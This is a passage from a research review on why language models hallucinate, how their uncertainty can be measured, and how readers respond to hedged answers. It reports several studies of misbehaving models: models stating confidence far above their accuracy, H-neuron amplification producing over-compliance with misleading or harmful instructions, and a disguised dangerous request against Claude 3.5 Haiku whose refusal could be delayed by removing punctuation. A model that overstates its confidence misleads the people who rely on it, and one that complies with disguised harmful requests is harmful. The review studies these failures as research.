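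The components that resisted make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. It contained 16 to 64 components per model, a median of 5.2% of the total. Their summed contributions alone gave the correct sign of the margin in 88% of test cases, so a small part of the network accounts for most of the choice.

Contributions towards answering built up over about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or abstained. They then fell sharply when it correctly abstained. When it wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before starting to fall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tendency to answer builds up early and that the correction comes late and is often too weak.

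The two groups of components follow this order less clearly. Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in all ten models, but in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model the average difference is only 2% of the network's depth.

#### Removing and amplifying them

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of components and counted errors on held-out test questions:

| Change to the model | Answered when unanswerable | Abstained when answerable |
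|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying either group shifted the balance in the expected direction. It reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much, so the models did not become better at telling the questions apart.

Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. This was roughly as expected, but in four of the ten models, more decisions flipped towards abstaining than towards answering. Unexpectedly, removing the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, just as tripling them had. It flipped 31.7% of decisions towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining.

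The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, which doesn't reveal which way the component pushes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps most where the model ought to abstain. The commitment-promoting group is better described as helping the model distinguish the two kinds of question, since removing it damaged that ability far more than removing the same number of random components.

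Nguyen and colleagues also amplified components by up to 1,000 times, which overwhelms almost everything else in the model's internal state. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting group never came close to eliminating wrongful answers. The team takes this as evidence that the abstaining signal is inherently weaker, but the scoring method could also explain the difference. Only 17 opening tokens count as abstaining, so if extreme amplification scrambles the output, almost any nonsense counts as an answer. That would remove abstentions in the first test and preserve answers in the second. Scrambling would also explain why, in eight of the ten models, amplifying the abstention-promoting components 100 times brought wrongful answers back to within about two percentage points of the original rate, after milder amplification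 had reduced them.

#### What counts as a wrong answer

The two worked examples in the paper show that an answer to an "unanswerable" question need not be a hallucination. Asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, Llama 3.2 3B replied that they can. The reply counts as an error because the dataset treats this as an open research problem, but it is hardly a fabrication. In the other example, the model was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many key Labour figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures returned. It replied that Labour's did not return. This agrees with the passage and corrects the mistaken question, but the benchmark accepts only an abstention. The 27% therefore includes some answers that are not false.

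The circuit also explains the Labour example poorly. Its components together contributed −5.2 to the margin, which favours abstaining, but the rest of the network outweighed them, leaving a full margin of +1.4, which favours answering.

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their work therefore does not cover the error about Kalai's birthday, since that question has an answer, though the model does not know it. The work on familiar names is closer to that case. The circuit does carry usable information, since a small classifier that uses its components' contributions makes better decisions than the margin alone.

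### Whether the two accounts agree

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention is the default and known answers switch it off. In the ten open models, answering builds up first and abstention has to overturn it. Both can be true because a default applies when no evidence of knowledge arrives, and it can take effect in a late layer. The push towards answering can start earlier, since the words of a question immediately suggest what kind of answer should follow. Both happen on the Batkin question, where one set of features pushes towards naming a sport while another set, stronger in the end, produces the apology.

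The accounts differ more over what goes wrong. If familiarity is the cause, recognizing the name suppresses the abstaining signal. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the signal is present but outweighed. The final margin can be the same in both cases, and its late fall when models wrongly answered would fit either account. Comparing the size of the abstaining signal when the model correctly abstains with its size when the model wrongly answers could tell them apart.

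The two accounts were also built on different questions. Familiarity with a name can't explain why a model answers a question about a passage that omits the answer, since every name in the passage may be well known. Familiarity is probably one of several inputs to a later choice between answering and abstaining. Nobody has yet traced both mechanisms in the same model on the same questions, so this way of combining the findings is reasonable but not established.

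### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched at a finer scale, among the individual neurons inside feed-forward blocks. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state in proportion to that number. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these measurements which answers were false, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons. The "H-neurons" are those it kept because false answers were more common when they were more active.

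The table compares this classifier with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns show results for questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Share of neurons used | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
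| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The classifier works with surprisingly few neurons. It was also 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions it had not been trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, it failed on questions about invented things, where a classifier using random neurons did better.

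To find out what these neurons do, the researchers turned their activity down to zero or up to three times its normal level. With more activity, models were generally more likely to accept a false premise (such as a question about a cat's feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, drop a correct answer when the user objected, and carry out harmful instructions, though the trend was not smooth in every model. Gao, Chen and colleagues call this behavior over-compliance and argue that guessing is one form of it, because the model puts satisfying the request for an answer above telling the truth.

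This idea would explain why a model can contain signs of uncertainty and still answer. But the four tests measure compliance, and only the one with false premises comes close to measuring invented facts. They don't show that turning the neurons down would stop a model from inventing a birthday. *H-Neurons* also leaves open how specific the neurons are. As *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out, *H-Neurons* showed that a classifier trained on one dataset also works on others, but it did not measure whether separate searches on different datasets would find the same neurons.

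The neurons still predicted false answers in the base models. Like the unknown-name features, they seem to originate in pretraining, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' theory.

### What fills the gap

A model that neither knows the answer nor abstains still has to write something. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models write in this situation by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, and another began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an invented artist. They describe three "fallback behaviours": repeating an earlier item word for word, rephrasing earlier text as patterned filler, and inventing new items.

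Weaker models mostly repeated themselves. Among the Pythia models, a family trained on the same data at eight sizes, larger ones gave more correct answers but also repeated less and invented more. On questions about made-up subjects, invented items rose from about 15% of answers in models below a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models abstained. The same shift happened during training. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens, and with more training it produced more true facts and more false ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, usually extended this shift.

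This helps explain why the errors of better models are harder to spot. Readers will notice that a list repeating "blue" nine times is broken, but they may accept a list of invented manga titles that sound plausible. Similarly, Ivgi and colleagues found that choosing tokens at random reduced repetition but increased hallucination.

The prompts pushed models to keep going, for example by demanding a list of 25 items, and many of the models were base models that had never learned to abstain. After instruction tuning, Llama 3 70B more often stopped early or changed the subject. The order of fallbacks is therefore best read as describing what models do when they keep writing. The order can also reverse within a long answer. As a model runs out of facts, it moves from true items to invented ones, then to filler and finally to repetition, so the later items on a long list deserve more suspicion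 than the first few.

#### How the first false token commits the rest

Invented text can also lead to more invention, because the model builds on what it has already written. Researchers call this snowballing. Suppose a model writes that Kalai was born on 3 July and the user then asks for his star sign. The most natural reply is now "Cancer", which follows from the date but is wrong about Kalai. The model may give this answer a high probability even though the date was a guess. Ivgi and colleagues similarly suggest that once a model settles on a fallback, the tokens that continue it may get high scores that no longer reflect the original uncertainty.

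The first token seems to determine much of the reply. In the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the preference before the first token disagreed with the full reply in only 2.4% of cases. In most of those, the model began with an answer and then reversed it.

A model that has started to invent an answer may have its best chance to stop at the end of a sentence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a disguised request for dangerous instructions, it began to comply before the harmful meaning had registered in its internal state. It finished the sentence, then began the next with "However" and refused. Asking it to leave out punctuation could delay the refusal. The pressure to finish a grammatical sentence would be the same if the model were inventing a date, though this case involved a harmful request rather than a gap in knowledge.

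## Whether a model's uncertainty can be measured or stated

Signs of uncertainty inside a model help users only if someone can turn them into a number or a warning. Researchers have tried to derive such a number from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement between repeated answers, classifiers applied to the model's internal state, and the confidence the model states when asked. A chatbot user can usually repeat a question or ask how sure the model is, but rarely has access to the probabilities or the internal state.

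Most comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one give 1. Only the order matters, so a model that put 95% on every right answer and 94% on every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, even though its wrong answers would look almost certain to be right. A score that sorts answers well may therefore still need recalibrating before it can be read as the probability that an answer is right.

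### Token probabilities

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. It is usually the product or average of the token probabilities in a single answer. Zhang and colleagues used the average in CalibraRL. On Natural Questions with the original Llama 3 8B, answers with higher scores were generally more accurate, but the calibration error was 0.318 and many wrong answers scored above 0.8.

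Averaging token probabilities can hide where the model was guessing. The invented probabilities for Kalai's birthday, 0.06 for the day and 0.15 for the month, average about 0.1. If the model writes a full sentence and its first five tokens, perhaps "Adam Kalai was born on", are nearly certain, the average rises to 0.74, though the date is no more reliable. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this problem, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, and the probability of one fact is still divided among its possible wordings.

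Multiple-choice questions remove the wording problem, since the answer is one letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters this way and found the largest ones well calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because the models were biased against choosing it. This suggests that models may also abstain too rarely, since abstaining also requires rejecting every specific answer.

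Kadavath and colleagues also found a partial fix for the overconfidence that post-training can cause. Dividing the token scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely restored calibration on three sets of questions. The division spreads out probabilities that training has pushed towards 1, without changing the order of the options. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that this kind of adjustment can't fix.

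### Self-assessment

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then judge it. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A".

Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples in the prompt, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers scoring above 50% were far more likely to be right than the rest. Showing the model five of its own attempts for comparison helped further with short answers, but less with programs and multi-step mathematics. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models. Models probably have trouble detecting their own mistakes because they tend to generate answers that they also rate as plausible.

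The researchers trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. This differs from judging whether a given answer is true. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, calculated the share that were right, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output to predict that share.

Suppose a model is asked which KRAS variant sotorasib targets and gives the right answer, G12C, in six runs out of ten. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, should be 0.6 whichever variant it is about to name. P(True), its estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct, should be near 1 for G12C and near 0 for G12D. A system can use P(IK) to decide whether to run a search before it answers, and P(True) to decide whether to show a particular answer.

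P(IK) predicts whether a model will answer correctly, which is not always the same as whether it knows the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it names a number at random, it will be right about three times in four. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small.

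P(IK) worked well on trivia but less well on most tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

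Calibration suffered more than the ability to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave nearly everything a low P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer. But P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a useful hint, although the training had included neither.

### Agreement between repeated answers

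A model that has learned a date should give the same one each time, while a model that is guessing should give several. Farquhar and colleagues measure this scatter with semantic entropy. The input is a question and a set of answers to it, and the output is a number that is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1.
2. Group them by meaning. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and puts them in the same group if they do.
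3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy.

If *p*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*, the entropy is

*SE* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, *p*ᵢ can be the share of answers in the group, which works about as well.

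Suppose five of ten answers give 3 July as a birthday, three give 15 June and two give 1 January. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03 nats. Ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, and ten identical dates would give 0, even if the date were wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models, none larger than 70 billion parameters. It had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for today's models. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy finds arbitrary errors.

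The software can group answers incorrectly. When the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Longer texts take more work to check because a model asked to write a paragraph again may change its subject. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over each claim's questions, predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But checking one paragraph this way takes dozens of extra answers.

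The more serious weakness is that a model's answers can agree and still be false. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, Farquhar said it would not catch consistent mistakes, and called confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can be certain and wrong even when it has learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first found trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly every time, both when it chose its most probable answer and when it sampled at random. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, which was either a childlike request for help with a school project or a description, with deliberate spelling mistakes, of two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

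In tests by Simhi and colleagues, some of a model's previously correct answers became wrong. They measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold.

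These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either of the two introductions did so under both, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. A larger Gemma model did no better than a smaller one.

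The percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer, so they are not the share of all hallucinations that are confident. The student introduction also states that guessing is better than leaving a blank, which invites errors. Still, these mistakes don't come from missing knowledge, and no certainty threshold will catch them without also rejecting many good answers. Simhi and colleagues left out confident errors where the model has learned a falsehood, so a certainty threshold may miss more errors than their figures suggest.

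### Classifiers trained on the internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, the list of numbers the model holds at some point in its computation. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the model's answer is right. Training a probe requires internal states from a set of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra computation to run, since the model computes those states anyway.

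Probes often do very well on the kind of question they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B in every domain it tested. Other kinds of questions are a harder test, and the results depend on how those questions differ from the training questions.

Changing the prompt has little effect on how well probes work. *HACK* (2025) trained probes to detect errors that models make despite knowing the answer, and found that performance fell by less than 5% when the introduction to the question changed. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes mostly still worked when the register changed, such as from clinical to everyday language, but that negated statements and questions from a different source caused failures. A probe that confuses a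 claim with its negation is a poor detector of truth, even if its average score is high.

Classifiers that use a model's neurons to detect false answers work less well on subjects they weren't trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers based on H-neurons, the small set of neurons that Gao, Chen and colleagues had linked to false answers. Across six subject areas, the average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.563 when they came from different ones. The original H-neuron classifiers had kept some accuracy on biomedical questions, but this broader test suggests that different subjects involve largely different neurons.

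Classifiers that read the whole internal state have similar trouble. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and leading detectors were close to random outside their training data, even when the new questions were similar to the ones they were trained on. *ICR Probe* (2025) had more success with a detector that tracks how the state changes from layer to layer. Its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was at least 0.66, which is better than chance, but a detector at that level would still misrank about a third of pairs containing one hallucinated and one correct answer.

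A probe can even do worse than chance on a new kind of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes worked well across five types of factual truth, but a probe trained on one kind of deliberate lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those types, meaning that it scored falsehoods above truths more often than not. Reversing its scores would help, but that requires already knowing that the probe ranks the new data backwards. Training on all the domains together produced a probe that worked well on all of them. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same improvement with P(IK), so the best remedy at present is more varied training data, although it helps less with kinds of error that nobody has thought to collect.

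#### Reading text from another model

Probes also work surprisingly well on text written by a different model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names and other entities as text is generated. When five models were each given text written by the others, the results were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on a model's own text. A company could therefore use an open model to check the output of a closed one.

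If the internal state of a model that only reads a claim predicts errors almost as well as that of the model that wrote it, a probe of the writing model is mostly measuring whether the claim looks true to a model with broad knowledge. The probe may reveal little about whether the writing model was guessing. It is useful for catching errors, but is weaker evidence that models are aware of gaps in their own knowledge.

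*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the same idea to grounding, or whether a source supports a claim. A separate model reads the finished text, and the probe uses only that model's internal state. Its AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on a question-answering test it had not trained on, but it transferred less well to dialogue and summaries. On the main benchmark, its AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately and averaged the results. Some tasks contain more hallucinations than others, so part of the higher score came from telling tasks apart. Users also need to set a new threshold for flagging text when they apply such a probe to new material.

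### Why agreement fails on unanswerable questions

Nguyen and colleagues compared several detectors on the questions they had used to study the choice between answering and abstaining. The detectors had to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These are averages over ten models and three sets of questions:

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | internal states from ten sampled answers | 0.51 |
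| Semantic entropy | meanings of ten sampled answers | 0.53 |
| MERA | probes that estimate the model's error | 0.63 |
| Multi-LLM | feedback from reviewer models | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | internal states from unlabelled answers | 0.71 |
| Margin between answering and abstaining | scores for the first token | 0.78 |
| HaMI | internal states of selected tokens | 0.84 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' classifier | contributions of 16 to 64 components | 0.86 |

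Semantic entropy was close to chance here, although it had reached 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' test. The two tests define success differently. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it could detect wrong answers to questions that have answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has many dates to choose from and no reason to prefer one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three answers.

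A model's answers to an unanswerable question may not vary. If a passage lacks the answer but contains a plausible substitute, the model may pick that substitute ten times. On the question about monitoring multiple sclerosis, it may say yes ten times. If it correctly abstains, ten versions of "I don't know" have the same meaning, so the entropy is zero, just as it is for ten correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these explanations, but in two of the ten models the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that answers to unanswerable questions tended to agree more than answers to answerable ones. Farquhar and colleagues had left SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions out of their test because those questions are designed to induce mistakes and don't in practice cause confabulations.

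The trained classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because half the questions from each set were available for training. A classifier could therefore learn features peculiar to those sets, such as the typical wording of a question about the future. Semantic entropy used the training questions only to set a threshold. A classifier built from random components outside the circuit also reached 0.76, which means much of the useful information is spread through the network.

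Nguyen and colleagues' classifier kept some of its advantage on new data. On SelfAware, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, it made the right decision 76% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the model's own margin. Across SelfAware and HotpotQA, the average gain was 6.9 points, down from 12.2 on the original sets. The classifier needs only one pass through the model before the answer begins, while semantic entropy needs ten complete answers and another model to compare them.

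Neither method can replace the other. A detector of unanswerable questions might not flag the question about Kalai's birthday, because that question has an answer, and semantic entropy can miss a question that has none.

### Confidence stated in words or percentages

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer, and the reply is more text, such as "95%". The model generates that number one token at a time, as it does the answer, so nothing in the procedure ties the number to the probabilities of the answer's tokens or to how often the model is right.

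Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models for a confidence level with each answer. The calibration error ranged from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA, but was near zero for the large models on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. A model that answers most questions correctly can be well calibrated on average just by stating high confidence every time. The models included GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the figures do not describe the newest models.

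Wu and colleagues also scored how useful the numbers would be to someone deciding when to accept an answer. Their scoring rule matches the one that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) at a confidence threshold *t*. The user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

- *s* for a correct answer
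- *s* + ln(1 − *s*) for a wrong one

A wrong answer at 50% confidence therefore loses about 0.19 points, and one at 99% loses about 3.6. On SimpleQA, all twelve models averaged below zero, so a program that stated 0% confidence every time would have scored higher. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and averaged −5.06. A model with that accuracy would average about the same if it claimed 99.9% confidence in every answer.

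Smaller models also overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered 16% to 29% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Sometimes the models did not give a number that software could read. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

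#### Whether the stated number reflects the internal signal

Stated confidence that is too high would still be useful if it tracked the model's internal uncertainty, since a simple correction could lower it. But the link is often weak. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and an internal signal, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Across 30 models and ten tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models often state higher confidence. Their stated confidence sometimes seemed to track their internal confidence more closely, but this did not reliably make the stated numbers better calibrated.

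A model's stated confidence may reflect how the model is about to behave more than whether its answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later answer or abstain than of whether it was correct. Token probabilities did track correctness after recalibration.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could extract a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from one direction in a model's internal state, while the model's stated confidence depended on another, almost perpendicular direction. This suggests that the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in wrong answers to a small set of components in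 the middle and later layers of two models.

#### Getting better numbers

Wu and colleagues reduced models' overconfidence by changing the request. They had models list several candidate answers with a probability for each, then took the most probable one. They also recalibrated the stated probabilities. If answers given 95% confidence are right 40% of the time on a set of questions with known answers, software can replace 95% with 40%. This method, isotonic regression, never reverses the confidence ranking of two answers. It can correct exaggeration, but if a model gives every answer 95%, recalibration can only replace that with another single number.

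Damani and colleagues used a calibration reward to train a model to state confidence levels that vary with the question, though the benefit shrank on unfamiliar tasks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* instead changes the model's internal state while it runs. A probe first estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the method then shifts the state along the direction for stated confidence until the model writes a matching number. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so users of a closed chatbot cannot apply it themselves.

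## Why readers do not notice the gap

Someone reading a chatbot's answer has only the text, without the probabilities or internal signals that researchers use to find likely errors. They judge it by habits that come from dealing with other people. People who don't know a date tend to hesitate or stay vague, because inventing details and keeping them consistent takes effort, so a colleague who names one at once, in a full sentence and with a detail or two, usually knows it. But a language model writes an invented date as quickly and fluently as one it learned.

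People are also used to looking for motives behind false claims. *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts hallucinations with human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive. When an AI system gives the wrong birthday for Adam Kalai, the error serves nobody's interests, so a reader who looks for a motive won't find one.

### How sure readers are, and how sure they should be

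Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty its readers perceive. They showed 301 people in the United States, most without specialist knowledge of the subjects, 40 questions each with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia, but did not show it to participants.

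Readers' confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' confidence, a difference that the researchers call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, the main cause was that readers trusted the answers too much. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as these AUROC figures show:

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
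| GPT-3.5 | exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may have widened the calibration gap. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who expected their usual performance would have overestimated them. But a general overestimate can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

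In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Median lengths were 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest version had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Readers trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

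Readers rated answers that began "I am sure" as most likely to be right, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only readers' estimates for answers where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved for all three models. Nobody used such an assistant, so the result only shows what matching wording to confidence could do.

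The matched wording did not improve readers' own answers to the exam questions. Across the exam experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers can learn from a warning that an answer is doubtful and still not know the right one. Most of these readers would have needed to look it up, but they were instructed to use only their own knowledge and the model's response.

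### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 members of the public eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and selected so that half were wrong. For two of these three groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

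The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct. The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two.

| Group | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
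| AI, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges clearly improved accuracy overall. The smaller improvement with impersonal hedges could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis suggests that the benefit came from less reliance on wrong AI answers, with no loss where the AI was right.

Hedging looks less helpful when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within the same group, because the hedges also reduced readers' reliance on right answers, though by less than on wrong ones. An impersonal hedge raised readers' accuracy by 15 points where the AI was wrong but lowered it by 12 where the AI was right. For a first-person hedge, the gain was eight points and the loss three or four.

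The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so any extra caution was likely to help. If the effects within each group stayed the same at other error rates, a random first-person hedge would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 30% of the time, and an impersonal one only above about 40%. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, hedges would need to track its errors to improve accuracy. Current models would struggle to provide such hedges because their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also finds.

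Hedging can also make a product less attractive. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. A developer could therefore lose users by making its chatbot convey uncertainty more honestly. But Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Relying on the Unreliable* that models' failure to convey uncertainty leads people to rely too much on wrong output.

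More detailed warnings do not necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and some saw the uncertain words shaded red. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

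Shading individual words made participants agree with the AI more often. One possible reason is that the unshaded words looked reliable. However, a word can have a high probability just because it is the obvious way to continue the sentence. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

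### From doubt to checking

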